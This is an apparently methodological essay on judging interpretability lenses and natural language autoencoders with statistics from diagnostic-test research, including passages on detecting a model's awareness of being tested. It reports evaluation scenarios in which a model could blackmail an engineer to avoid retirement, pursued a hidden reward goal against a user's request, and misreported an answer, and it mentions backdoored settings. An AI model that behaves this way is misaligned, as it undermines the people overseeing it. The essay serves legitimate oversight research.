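*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains two copies of the model under study, one to describe activations and the other to rebuild them from the descriptions. Both copies first train on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which was asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each passage. Reinforcement learning then rewards descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions. The resulting natural language autoencoders (NLAs) recover 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

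Because the reward depends only on reconstruction, a description can contain false statements and still score well. For a passage about Korean historical records, an NLA named a source that the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a substantial rate of such errors, and the rate stayed about the same throughout training. The descriptions were more reliable about themes than details, and claims that recurred at neighboring tokens were more often true. Anyone can check claims about a passage by reading it, but there is no such check for a claim that the model suspects it is being tested.

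### Evaluation awareness

In the first comparison, a language model graded the NLA's descriptions and flagged positions where the description included a claim that the situation was a test, but the model being studied hadn't written this. In the original NLA study, two researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the automatic grader on 97% of them. The grader therefore interprets descriptions much as people do, but the descriptions themselves may be wrong or incomplete. In one test, where Opus 4.6 could blackmail an engineer to avoid being retired, it sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, but the NLA's descriptions of the tokens right next to those remarks didn't mention this suspicion.

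Gurnee and colleagues reduced the J-lens readout to a single score by taking the average log-probability of "fictional" and "simulation", subtracting the average for 100 unrelated words such as "recipe" and "guitar", and averaging the result over the layers where J-lens readouts make sense. They applied the J-lens and the NLA at the start of every assistant turn in a set of auditing transcripts, about 94,000 positions in total. The NLA flagged 198 positions, which tended to have higher J-lens scores than 594 of the unflagged positions, with an AUC of 0.853.

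This is substantial agreement, but the flags are so rare that the J-lens score would be a poor substitute for the NLA. A cutoff that caught half of the flagged positions and 5% of the others would select about 100 flagged positions and 4,700 unflagged ones. Some of those 4,700 might be cases of awareness that the NLA missed, but we can't tell how many from this comparison. The comparison also lacks a baseline based only on the transcript. If some scenarios are more obviously artificial than others, both methods could be responding to the same text.

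Gurnee and colleagues also repeated three checks from the NLA study that don't need the NLA's labels. The first used a direction derived from prompts about being tested. Adding it to the activations raised the J-lens score on all six sets of evaluations, and subtracting it lowered the score. This is the weakest of the three, because the direction may overlap with the lens's own directions for "simulation" and "fictional".

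The second check used evaluation prompts rewritten to look like real requests, with the task unchanged. The score fell on all 11 sets, significantly on eight. This is better evidence, although the rewriting also removes exam-like wording that could affect the score directly. Finally, 12 of 16 evaluations scored higher than real coding sessions, but only 10 scored higher than ordinary conversations.

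Nanda calls these results fairly impressive but not conclusive. He isn't convinced that NLAs are a good way to detect evaluation awareness, and he expects the two methods to be correlated because both rely on the structure of the model's embedding space. He still thinks their agreement supports each of them somewhat. If the J-lens showed signs of awareness during an evaluation, he would think it moderately more likely that the model had noticed the test.

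Agreement with an NLA also doesn't guarantee that a score predicts behavior. With the Anthropic word list, the J-lens did only slightly better than chance on Donnelly and colleagues' model organism, although that was a different model with a different kind of label.

### An auditing agent with different tools

The second comparison is closer to how an investigator would use a lens. An agent running on Opus 4.6 receives a transcript and some claims about what the model was thinking, and decides whether each claim is true. It can request a readout at any token. Depending on the condition, it gets the J-lens's top 25 tokens, an NLA description or sparse-autoencoder features. Another language model scores each answer out of ten, half for correctness and half for the evidence cited. The test covers 18 claims about six transcripts, and the agent assesses each claim ten times.

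The answer key comes from the findings of the NLA study. This favors the agent with the NLA, because that agent gets the same kind of evidence that produced the key.

Even so, the J-lens agent did about as well as the NLA agent on four of the six transcripts. Across those four, the model declined to blackmail someone, planned a rhyme, replaced a rigged calculator's answer with its own, and kept writing 48 after working out that the answer was 24. The J-lens agent also did modestly better than the sparse-autoencoder agent on four claims and worse on one.

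The J-lens agent did much worse than the NLA agent on the other two transcripts. In one, a user writes in English about drinking vodka late at night, and the model replies in Russian. The J-lens agent scored 6.0 and the NLA agent 9.9. One claim in the answer key was that the model represented the user as Russian before it had read the word "vodka". The J-lens showed no Russian-related tokens at those early positions, so its agent answered that the claim was false.

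Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have some independent evidence for their account. The model still answered in Russian when they replaced "vodka" with "champagne", and they later found faulty training examples that paired translated English prompts with untranslated replies. But the replacement shows only that the model didn't need the word "vodka". It may have settled on Russian later in the message. So the J-lens agent could have been right about the early positions, but it could also have missed something because it saw only one layer.

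In the other transcript, a system prompt rewards even numbers, the user asks for an odd one, and the model answers 42. The J-lens agent scored 4.5 and the NLA agent scored 10.0. One claim was that the model knew it had met a hidden goal and suspected it was being tested. The J-lens showed "reward", "contestant" and "rejection", which the J-lens agent called suggestive but far from conclusive.

That caution seems reasonable. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description and steered the model with the difference, the model gave more odd answers. This supports the claim that the model represents the reward, but not the claim that it suspects a test. They also found that the behavior depended on small details of the prompt and didn't seem to replicate on the public version of the model.

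Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that their answer key relies on a tool that may be unreliable. Nanda finds the key plausible and the comparison noisy but useful. He doesn't know whether the lens, the agent's setup or the labels caused the two poor results, and he suggests that a single token such as "reward" may be too ambiguous.

One improvement would be to score only claims supported by evidence from outside the NLA. In the calculator case, for example, tracing influence through sparse-autoencoder features confirmed that the model had computed its own answer before the tool returned one. However, an answer key built from such evidence could favor the sparse-autoencoder agent.

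### Two imperfect tests and six unknowns

Medical researchers often have to evaluate a diagnostic test without a perfect test to compare it with. They want to know its sensitivity, the share of infected people it detects, and its specificity, the share of uninfected people it clears. For a lens, sensitivity is $s$ from the discussion of blank readouts, and specificity is $1-f$.

Treating one of the tests as correct biases the estimated error rates of the others. Walter and Irwig give the example of assuming that a senior clinician always makes the right diagnosis. Using an NLA as an answer key causes the same problem, because each of its false alarms counts as a miss by the J-lens.

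Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed how to estimate the error rates of two tests without assuming that either is correct. Their method applies both tests to everyone in two groups with different rates of disease. Each person has one of four possible pairs of results, and because each group's size is fixed, only three of its four counts are free to vary. The two groups together therefore give six independent counts to estimate six unknowns, which are the sensitivity and specificity of each test and the prevalence of the disease in each group.

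Suppose lenses A and B each read 1,000 activations from two groups of prompts, and a hit means that "France" is in the lens's top ten. The first group of prompts should often make the model think of France, and the second only occasionally. These are invented counts:

| Group | Both hit | Only A hits | Only B hits | Neither hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 385 | 275 | 105 | 235 |
| 2 | 100 | 140 | 60 | 700 |

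A's hit rate is 0.66 in group 1 and 0.24 in group 2, and B's is 0.49 and 0.16. With $\theta_g$ for the share of activations in group $g$ that contain France, the differences between the groups are

$$(\theta_1-\theta_2)(s_A-f_A)=0.42,\qquad (\theta_1-\theta_2)(s_B-f_B)=0.33$$

If the two lenses' hits were unrelated, both would hit in 0.66 × 0.49 = 0.3234 of group 1. They actually do so in 0.385, an excess of 0.0616. In group 2 the excess is 0.100 − 0.24 × 0.16, which is also 0.0616. If the lenses make independent errors, the excess can only arise because both respond to France, and it equals

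$$\theta_g(1-\theta_g)(s_A-f_A)(s_B-f_B)$$

The excess is the same in both groups, so $\theta_2=1-\theta_1$. (The numbers are chosen to make this step easy, and Hui and Walter give a general formula.) Dividing the excess by 0.42 × 0.33 leaves one equation in one unknown:

$$\frac{\theta_1(1-\theta_1)}{(2\theta_1-1)^2}=\frac{0.0616}{0.1386}=\frac{4}{9}$$

Its solutions are $\theta_1=0.8$ and $\theta_1=0.2$. If $\theta_1=0.8$, lens A has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and lens B has 60% and 95%. If $\theta_1=0.2$, lens A would show "France" in 10% of the activations that contain it and 80% of those that don't. Hui and Walter exclude such mirror-image solutions by assuming that the standard test is of some practical use.

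They tried the method on two tuberculosis tests, using data from a school district and a sanatorium. They estimated that prevalence was 2.7% in the school district and 71.7% in the sanatorium, and that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of cases. Among 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by culture, the tests actually missed 3.0% and 3.3%. Lens researchers have no equivalent of culture results to check their estimates against.

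The method also assumes that each test has the same error rates in both groups. This may not hold for lenses, since the group of prompts that evokes France more often may also evoke it more strongly. With six counts and six unknowns, no data are left to check the assumptions. A third group of prompts would help because it adds three counts and only one unknown.

### Errors that lenses share

Hui and Walter considered independent errors reasonable for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test. The logit lens, tuned lens, J-lens and R-lens all read the same activation and use the same unembedding, so they will all tend to miss a concept that has no token of its own. A bonus for common tokens in the final normalization will also raise the same words in all their lists. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*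 describes the same problem in medical tests, which may measure the same substance or all work better on severe cases.

In the invented example, suppose that France was actually present in all 1,000 activations in group 1 and in 250 in group 2, but that a fifth of these represented it in a form neither lens can read. On that fifth, both lenses would give the same results as if France were absent. The table and the estimated sensitivities of 80% and 60% would be unchanged, but the true sensitivities would be 66% and 49%. The method counts shared misses as correct negatives, which makes both lenses look better than they are, and collecting more activations wouldn't reveal the error. Shared false alarms inflate the specificity estimates in the same way, because the method counts them as correct detections.

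With more tests, ignoring errors that some of them share can make a test that doesn't share those errors look less accurate than it is. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, simulated four similar blood tests and a bacterial culture whose errors were unrelated to theirs. When the blood tests tended to miss the same infected people and the analysis ignored this, it underestimated the culture's specificity because it treated infections that only the culture detected as false positives. The 95% interval for that specificity contained the true value in only 8.3% of simulations. Similarly, an analysis of four lenses with a shared decoder and one unrelated method could penalize the unrelated method for finding what all four lenses missed.

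A majority vote among lenses has the same weakness. *Investigation of the performance of serological assays used for Lyme disease testing* scored tests against the consensus of those same tests, and notes that this may have artificially raised or lowered some scores.

Statisticians can include the correlation in the model, but this adds unknowns, and Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021), in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, point out that the data may then no longer determine a unique answer. With five tests, Keddie and colleagues could estimate the correlation, and they recommend doing so even when it is only suspected. In data from 320 patients in Thailand, they found that models that allowed for correlation between only two of the four blood tests predicted too few patients on whom all five tests agreed. A researcher with five lenses could look for the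 same warning sign, which would be more unanimous readouts than the model predicts.

Treating the culture as perfect underestimated the blood tests' specificity by 10% to 20%, and even the model that ignored the correlation did better. An analysis like Hui and Walter's may therefore work better than using an NLA as the answer key, even if the analysis's assumptions are partly wrong.

### Checking only the disagreements

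It seems efficient to accept the cases where two lenses agree and use a third method, such as an ablation, to settle the rest. Medical researchers call this discrepant analysis. The motive is understandable, because a new test may be more sensitive than the reference test, and its extra detections would then count as false positives (Green, Black and Johnson, 1998, *Evaluation of Bias in Diagnostic-Test Sensitivity and Specificity Estimates*).

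The trouble is that every agreement counts as correct for the new test, and each disagreement that goes to the third test can only remove an error. The new test's score therefore can't fall, whatever the third test finds. The table shows lens A's scores on group 2 of the invented data (with independent errors again), taking lens B as the original reference:

| How the reference answer is decided | Sensitivity of A | Specificity of A |
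|---|---|---|
| Lens B decides every case | 62.5% | 83.3% |
| A coin toss settles disagreements | 85.0% | 91.3% |
| A perfect judge settles disagreements | 87.2% | 90.6% |
| True values | 80.0% | 90.0% |

Settling the two lenses' disagreements by coin toss raises lens A's measured sensitivity by more than 20 points. Even a perfect judge makes lens A look better than it is, because nobody checks the 16 activations where both lenses missed France or the four where both wrongly reported it. Correlated errors would make this worse, because the lenses would make more of the same mistakes.

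*Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* finds that the bias usually favors the test under evaluation. Hadgu (1999), in *Discrepant analysis*, calls the method biased and unscientific, and disputes claims that it estimates specificity with less bias than comparison with laboratory culture does. In the invented example, discrepant analysis comes closer to the truth than lens B alone, but it errs in the new lens's favor. Guidance from the FDA, the US regulator of medical tests, also gives special attention to the problems with this practice.

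The effect appears in real evaluations too. In *Verification of the ProPneumo-1 assay for the simultaneous detection of Mycoplasma pneumoniae*, the reported sensitivity for one of the two bacteria rose from 91% to 100% after retesting, and the specificity from 96% to 100%. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* handles disagreements better, because the researchers investigated them and published the findings but didn't use the findings to recalculate the test's performance.

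Disagreements are more useful for deciding which of two lenses is better, because a case where both give the same answer adds equally to both scores. In group 2, a perfect judge who checked only the disagreements would find that lens A has exactly 40 more correct hits and 40 more false alarms than lens B. *Discordant pair analysis for sample efficient model evaluation* uses a related approach to compare two versions of a model. After adjudicating only 307 of 4,302 episodes, it estimated the updated version's specificity at 87.5%, close to the 88.9% from a separate validation.

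The judge has to be independent of both lenses, however. An R-lens would be a poor judge between a J-lens and a logit lens, because it would probably share more errors with the J-lens. (How to choose disagreements for a benchmark is a separate problem.)

### How much agreement adds

If the two lenses make errors independently, both show "France" in 100 activations in group 2, and it is really there in 96 of them. Lens B alone is right in 120 of its 160 hits, or 75%. But if lens A repeated all 40 of lens B's false alarms, only 96 of 136 joint hits would be correct, or 71%, and agreement between the lenses would be slightly worse evidence than lens B's readout alone.

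An NLA and a J-lens should share fewer false alarms than two lenses with a common decoder. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the model writing an NLA's descriptions could infer things that aren't in the activation. A J-lens applies a fixed matrix and has little capacity to do this, so the two are unlikely to produce the same false detail. A specific detail that appears in both is therefore probably in the activation.

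A concept that appears in both readouts may still be an association rather than something the model has inferred. If the text mentions vodka, the activation could encode an association with Russia and produce "Russian" in both readouts, whether or not the model has inferred anything about the user. Distinguishing the two requires an intervention or a control prompt, such as a cocktail recipe that mentions vodka.

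Agreement that a concept is absent is weaker evidence, because both methods can report only what the model can put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoor trigger that other methods can detect but the model can't describe. An NLA and a J-lens might both miss that trigger, and their agreement would look like reliable evidence that it is absent.

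## Small and reused prompt sets

Many of the comparisons above depend on a few dozen prompts. The multihop set used to introduce the J-lens has 50 intermediates, and the R-lens ablation used 30 questions. On sets this small, chance alone can put one lens well ahead of another, especially if someone tried several versions of a lens and reported the best. Other researchers have also reused or imitated Anthropic's prompts since July 2026, so a quirk in those prompts can affect several results.

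### Who used the public prompts

The *jacobian-lens* repository includes two prompt sets, one for repeating the original paper's experiments and one for comparing lenses. Both are under the Apache 2.0 license, which lets anyone copy and change them. Some later projects copied the prompts exactly, and others kept the categories but wrote new items.

Two projects mostly used their own prompts. *jspace lenses* (solarkyle) released J-lenses for five open models and tested them on trivia questions. *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) presented a viewer for reading and editing activations with the logit lens and the J-lens, and tested both lenses on simple lookup tasks and two-hop questions.

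| Work | Prompts | Relation to Anthropic's sets |
|---|---|---|
| *The Jacobian lens* | all six evaluation sets | exact copy |
| *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* | 103 single-token multihop prompts, for a side analysis | taken from the public prompts |
| *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* | 2,400 multihop prompts, for the main results | new items in a similar format |
| *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* | six tasks with the same names | probably copies, but the paper doesn't say so |
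| R-lens evaluation | five sets | similar content, without order of operations |
| Zahedi and colleagues | capitals, companies, antonyms, translations, two-hop questions | separate items |
| solarkyle | per model, 500 TriviaQA questions and 100 about real or invented entities | unrelated |

The 103 prompts are hard to match to the public files. They outnumber the 50 intermediates in the multihop evaluation set, so either several prompts share an intermediate or some come from the other collection. Anyone repeating that analysis should record which file they used.

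A copied prompt can also differ slightly from the original. *jacobian-lens* applies the lens at the second-to-last token in its example about the boot-shaped country. solarkyle has almost the same example, but words the question slightly differently and applies the lens at the last token.

Exact copies of prompts are good for testing a lens on a new model, because any change in the results can't be due to the prompts. But if Anthropic's wording happens to favor the J-lens, every copy will favor it, and only new prompts can reveal this bias. Public prompts may also end up in the training data of later models, which could then memorize the answers and skip the intermediate step.

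### What thirty prompts can show

Suppose a lens finds the intermediate on 18 of 30 prompts, a hit rate of 60%. The Wilson interval, a standard 95% interval for a proportion $\hat p$ measured on $n$ cases, is

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96$$

For a score of 18 out of 30, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 75%. Narrowing it to five points either way would take about 370 prompts. This calculation assumes that the prompts are randomly drawn from the ones we care about. Handwritten prompts aren't a random sample, so the real uncertainty is larger.

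Two lenses usually run on the same prompts, and a comparison should use this. Say that both lenses succeed on 10 of the 30 prompts, both fail on 9, lens A alone succeeds on 8 and lens B alone on 3. Lens A scores 60% and lens B 43%. The 19 prompts on which they had the same result can't favor either lens. If the lenses were equally good, each of the other 11 would be like a coin toss. The exact McNemar test calculates how often coin tosses would give a split at least this uneven. With $b$ and $c$ for the two counts and $b > c$,

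$$p = 2\sum_{i=0}^{c}\binom{b+c}{i}\left(\frac12\right)^{b+c}$$

For 8 and 3 this gives 0.23, so a gap of 17 points on 30 prompts could easily be luck. With 11 such prompts, the split would have to be at least 10 to 1 to get $p$ below 0.05. On 120 prompts with the same proportions, the counts would be 32 and 12, and $p$ would be about 0.004.

*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) provides a real example of this size. It uses lenses to look for prompts on which the language model Minerva-7B apparently holds a word internally without saying it. In the later middle layers, the J-lens flagged 25 of 125 cases and the logit lens flagged 21. They disagreed on only four cases, all flagged by the J-lens alone. The paper describes the J-lens's "absolute dominance" in these layers, but four out of four gives a $p$ of 0.125.

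Detecting a large effect takes far fewer prompts. In Gemma-3-4B-it, Zahedi and colleagues found that swapping one country for another along J-lens directions produced the new country's capital for 73% of 100 pairs, compared with 2% for logit-lens directions at the same layer. The exact McNemar test gave a $p$-value of about $10^{-19}$.

### Counting cases instead of rows

A results file can have thousands of rows and still contain only 30 cases. In the R-lens ablation, the model answered each of 30 questions eight times, which makes 240 answers. If the model doesn't know a fact, all eight answers will probably be wrong, so the last seven add little information. With $m$ answers to each of $n$ questions and a correlation of $\rho$ between answers to the same question, the effective number of independent cases is

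$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{nm}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

A correlation of 0.5 would reduce the 240 answers to about 53 independent ones, and a correlation of 0.8 to about 36.

Layers have the same problem, because each layer passes most of its vector on to the next. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* divides the network into four bands of layers, and the J-lens flags more prompts in every band (14 against 12, 23 against 20, 25 against 21 and 17 against 15). The same few prompts could be responsible for all four leads, so they don't count as four separate wins. The J-lens's losses at all 11 layers of GPT-2 small aren't 11 separate losses either. Ni and Zou avoid the problem by averaging the layers into one value per record before they calculate anything else.

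Paraphrases of a prompt all depend on whether the model can work out the same concept. To test the effect of wording, *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* worded each of 1,518 questions in three ways, which gave 4,554 prompts but no new concepts. The paper's main benchmark also has some repetition. Its 2,400 prompts come in pairs that share a relation, such as the boundary of something, and 201 of its 2,113 distinct concepts appear more than once.

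Experimental settings can be related too. Petrowitsch and colleagues compared lenses in 12 settings, all built from five backdoors in one base model. They trained one backdoor in two ways, which gave six settings, and then made a second version of each that suppresses the backdoor's traces. The J++-lens beat the logit lens in all 12. If the settings were independent, a two-sided sign test would give a $p$ of about 0.0005, but with only five independent backdoors the lowest possible $p$ is 0.0625.

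The remedy is to resample whole families of prompts:

1. Group prompts that share an intermediate or a description, or that paraphrase each other. Do this before scoring anything.
2. Within each family, average the difference between the two lenses over layers, samples and paraphrases.
3. Draw families at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original set, and average their differences.
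4. Repeat this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the averages is the interval.

With fewer than about 20 families, the interval tends to be too narrow, and an exact test on the families is safer. In the example with 30 prompts, suppose five of lens A's eight solo successes came from one family of questions about Mars. Counting that family once leaves four families for lens A and three for lens B, and the evidence that lens A is better disappears.

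### Picking the best of several variants

The R-lens's three rules don't specify how to treat the many sub-networks of a mixture-of-experts model, so its developers tried several treatments. According to *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, the released R-lenses for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B are the "best-reading" of the variants tried. Neither this model card nor the original R-lens write-up names the prompts used to test the variants. If the same prompts were later used to compare the R-lens with the J-lens, that comparison is biased in favor of the R-lens on these two models.

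The size of this effect is easy to estimate. Suppose that five variants all have a true hit rate of 60%, and that each gets a score on 30 prompts. The standard error of a score is about 9 points. The largest of five independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.16 standard errors above the mean. The winner should therefore look better than it is by about

$$1.16\sqrt{\frac{0.6\times0.4}{30}}\approx 0.10$$

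or 10 points. Variants of one lens tend to succeed on the same prompts, which makes the problem smaller. If their scores have a correlation of $r$, the overstatement shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{1-r}$, to about 5 points when $r=0.8$.

Choosing among variants can't explain all of the R-lens's advantage. All the dense models and the third mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, use the same fixed rules. If the released lenses are the ones the developers tested, the R-lens improved on the J-lens in all of these except the smallest dense model. On Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, it showed no advantage even after a sweep. The most doubtful claim is that the advantage grows with model size, because the largest gain came from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, where the developers had picked the variant.

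*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* makes a similar choice openly. It tests the standard J-lens and six altered versions on the same six tasks, using one model and reporting no intervals. Building the lens from only the 20% of position pairs with the largest derivatives raised the average count of correct readouts from 18.71 to 22.14, and using only 10% raised it to 22.00. This is mildly reassuring, because a version that won by luck is less likely to have a close variant that does equally well. But the two versions share so much data that much of the same luck affects both scores.

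The choice can also be about how to use a lens. Donnelly and colleagues chose the best of 22 scoring rules for their J-lens, and their headline results use the token position where the lens did best. Their 95% intervals, such as 0.615 to 0.699 on the harmful requests, don't account for either choice.

The simplest protection is to choose the layer on some prompts and report the score on others. Zahedi and colleagues had picked the best of the model's 34 layers for each kind of swap. To check this, they repeated the choice 20 times, each time choosing the layer on a random half of the pairs and scoring it on the other half. The success rates changed by at most five percentage points. Braun and colleagues avoided the problem by using a depth two-thirds of the way up for every model and experiment.

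The J++-lens needs particular care because its developers fitted it partly on practice questions. One example from Petrowitsch and colleagues asks for the number of chambers in the organ that pumps blood, which is very close in style to Anthropic's multihop prompts. Those prompts would be a poor test of the J++-lens, even if none of them appeared in its fitting data. The backdoors are a fairer test because they are unrelated to the fitting questions.

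### What happened to ImageNet

Researchers in other areas of machine learning have tuned their methods against the same public test sets for years. *The Reusable Holdout* (Dwork and colleagues, 2015) proposes a way to limit the resulting overfitting. A procedure keeps part of the data hidden and compares a method's scores on the open and hidden data. It returns the open score unless the two differ by more than a threshold, in which case it returns the hidden score with some random noise added. Researchers therefore learn very little about the hidden data and can keep using it for longer.

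Someone could do the same for lenses, with Anthropic's prompts as the open set and new ones as the hidden set. The noise has to be large enough to conceal individual prompts but small enough for the answers to be useful. This is feasible with thousands of hidden prompts but probably not with 50.

Recht and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, examined how much reuse had damaged ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark. They collected new photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could, and tested existing models on them. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the ranking of the models stayed largely the same. They found that the new images were probably slightly harder, and saw little sign that researchers had overfitted to the old ones.

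This is a good reply to the worry that years of reuse make a ranking meaningless, but it is less reassuring about small differences between lenses than about large ones. Picking the best of five equally good variants adds about a quarter of a point to the winner's score on ImageNet's usual test set of 50,000 images, compared with 10 points on a set of 30 prompts.

The 2,400 new prompts in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* are a partial equivalent of the new photographs. GPT-5.5 wrote them from concepts and answers that a different team supplied. On all five models, Concept Lens scored 15 to 24 points higher with the R-lens than with the J-lens. This supports the earlier finding that the R-lens shows intermediate concepts better, although Concept Lens also relies on the model to complete phrases. A closer equivalent would be new prompts for each of Anthropic's six categories, written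 by people who haven't seen any readouts. Every lens could then run on both the old and new prompts.

### Tidy words

The intermediates in Anthropic's prompts each fit in a single token, and the best-known examples, such as Mars and Italy, are names. Zahedi and colleagues found that names may be unusually easy for the J-lens. In Gemma-3-4B-it, the J-lens ranked a country first or second at the country's own token from layer 1 onward. At layer 4, it ranked the words in the study's antonym and translation prompts only about 200th at their own tokens. Words with more dictionary senses ranked worse, with correlations of 0.45 for antonyms and 0.71 for translations.

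They suggest that this comes from averaging over contexts. A country's name has much the same effect everywhere, but "flat" has 24 senses in the WordNet dictionary, and the model doesn't select one until about layer 16. J-lens swaps also failed for these words, succeeding at most 1% of the time. Copying the whole activation from another prompt worked 80% to 88% of the time, so the activation did contain the necessary information.

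These words appeared in the prompts, so the result may not apply to intermediates that are never written out. It also comes from one fairly small model. Still, it is a reason to expect a set full of countries and planets to overstate how well the J-lens reads ordinary words.

Improvements to a lens can also depend on the kind of prompt. In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, the version that keeps 20% of position pairs raised the count from 40.07 to 48.40 on multilingual prompts and from 12.82 to 17.36 on order of operations. On multihop prompts, it lowered the count slightly, from 16.58 to 16.35. Testing only multihop prompts would have shown no benefit.

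### From one model to another

Prompts that are too hard for a small model add nothing to a paired test, but removing them separately for each model makes results harder to compare across models. The R-lens evaluation kept only the multihop and multilingual questions that each model answered correctly, so the larger models' sets probably include more hard questions. If the R-lens helps most on hard questions, its advantage would seem to grow with model size even if it worked equally well in every model. Reporting a second score on the questions that all the models answer correctly would show whether the growth comes from model size or from the harder questions.

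The wording of a prompt can change a comparison between models just as much. In *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, when prompts were phrased as questions, Concept Lens succeeded on 56% of them with Gemma-3-12B and 31% with Llama-3.1-8B. It succeeded on 43% with both models when the prompts asked them to identify the answer from a description.

The same paper shows a ranking of lenses that holds across models in one test and breaks down in another. These are the R-lens version's leads over the J-lens version, in percentage points:

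| Model | Full method | Right concept added to the candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6 | 4.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 15.2 | −0.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 24.2 | −8.3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 17.2 | 10.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 15.3 | −1.5 |

The first column reflects both finding the right phrase and ranking it, while the second reflects only ranking. On 2,400 prompts, gaps of 8 and 10 points are too large to be chance, but they have opposite signs for two Qwen models. The R-lens's advantage in finding phrases seems to carry over between models, but its advantage in ranking them doesn't.

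Models also differ in where a lens is useful. By the paper's criteria, the J-lens gives sustained intermediate content from layer 4 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, but only from layer 34 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B. A score for the first half of the network would therefore cover mostly useful layers in the smaller model but few in the larger one. The depth that Braun and colleagues fixed in advance is within the useful range of all five models.

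The J-lens may be less necessary for a looped model. According to *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, the internal states of one such model, Huginn-0125, are already close to its output vocabulary. In the paper's example, the logit lens shows the right word weakly, and the J-lens only makes it stand out more. This example is a single readout chosen as typical of the model, so it illustrates the claim but doesn't measure how often it holds.

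Anyone claiming that one lens is better in general should therefore count models as cases, just as they would count families of prompts for a claim about prompts. The R-lens version of Concept Lens won on all five models, which gives a $p$ of 0.0625 if the models are independent. They probably aren't independent, because two are Llama models and two are Qwen models.

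## Assembling a set of failure cases

The obvious way to test a new lens is to collect prompts on which the old lens fails and see whether the new one does better. This makes almost any new lens look good. Suppose two lenses are equally good, and each succeeds on 60% of cases, independently of the other. Out of 1,000 cases, both succeed on 360, each succeeds alone on 240, and both fail on 160. Their scores then depend on which cases someone keeps:

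| Cases kept | Number | Old lens | New lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1,000 | 60% | 60% |
| Cases the old lens misses | 400 | 0% | 60% |
| Cases either lens misses | 640 | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Cases on which exactly one succeeds | 480 | 50% | 50% |

Suppose two lenses each succeed on 60% of 1,000 cases, and their errors are unrelated. If the set keeps only the 400 cases the old lens misses, the old lens scores 0% and the new one 60%, although they are equally good. Keeping all 640 cases that at least one of them misses treats the two alike. Each then scores 37.5%, which is lower than its success rate on the full 1,000 cases. This larger set is still unfair for comparing them with a third lens, because nobody used the third lens's failures to choose the cases. If the third lens were equally good and its errors were unrelated to the others', it would score 60% on the same 640 cases.

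Real lenses fail on many of the same cases, which shrinks the false lead but doesn't remove it. If each lens succeeded on 60% of the 1,000 cases, and both succeeded on the same 500, the new lens would succeed on 100 of the 400 cases the old lens failed. On those 400 cases, the new lens would score 25% and the old lens 0%.

### Evidence from language benchmarks

By 2021, language models were scoring as well as people on many standard tests, so some benchmark designers kept only the examples that an existing model, called the adversary, got wrong. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, object that a new model can top such a benchmark by being "different without being better". It only has to make different errors from the adversary, because the examples that would expose those errors have been removed. Filtering also tends to remove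 all the examples that test skills the adversary has already mastered.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, filtered four datasets, with 18 models taking turns as the adversary. Their procedure trains many simple classifiers on the adversary's representations and discards the examples that most of these classifiers get right. On one dataset, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest adversary, none scored above 45%, and the ranking of the models changed with the choice of adversary.

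Almost every model fell several places in the ranking when the adversary came from the same pretrained model, and none rose, even though Phang and colleagues had trained the evaluated copy separately from the adversary. Similarly, a set of J-lens failures will probably be harder for an R-lens, which shares most of the J-lens's construction, than for a natural language autoencoder.

An easy way to check whether some of the old lens's failures were accidents of fitting is to refit it on different text and score the refitted copy on those failures. If the copy succeeds on 15% of them, some were accidents, and the new lens has to beat 15% rather than zero.

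Phang and colleagues also found that filtering was more likely to select examples on which human annotators disagreed. In a lens benchmark, the equivalent would be a prompt like the one about strangers with phones, where it is debatable whether the model represents "fame" at all. If every lens misses "fame", the reference answer may be wrong, even though the prompt looks like a very hard case.

There are still good reasons to use hard cases. In the experiments, stronger adversaries generally produced tests that were harder for all the models, and some changes in ranking are normal once most scores are close to chance. Phang and colleagues think contentious examples can be valuable if the scoring reflects the disagreement. Easy cases also require more examples to show an improvement. Bowman and Dahl estimate that detecting an improvement from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many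 examples as detecting one from 80% to 81%.

Hard cases are therefore worth collecting, as long as no lens in the comparison had a special role in choosing them. Phang and colleagues recommend testing a wide range of models and not using the adversary to measure the set's difficulty.

### Where cases come from

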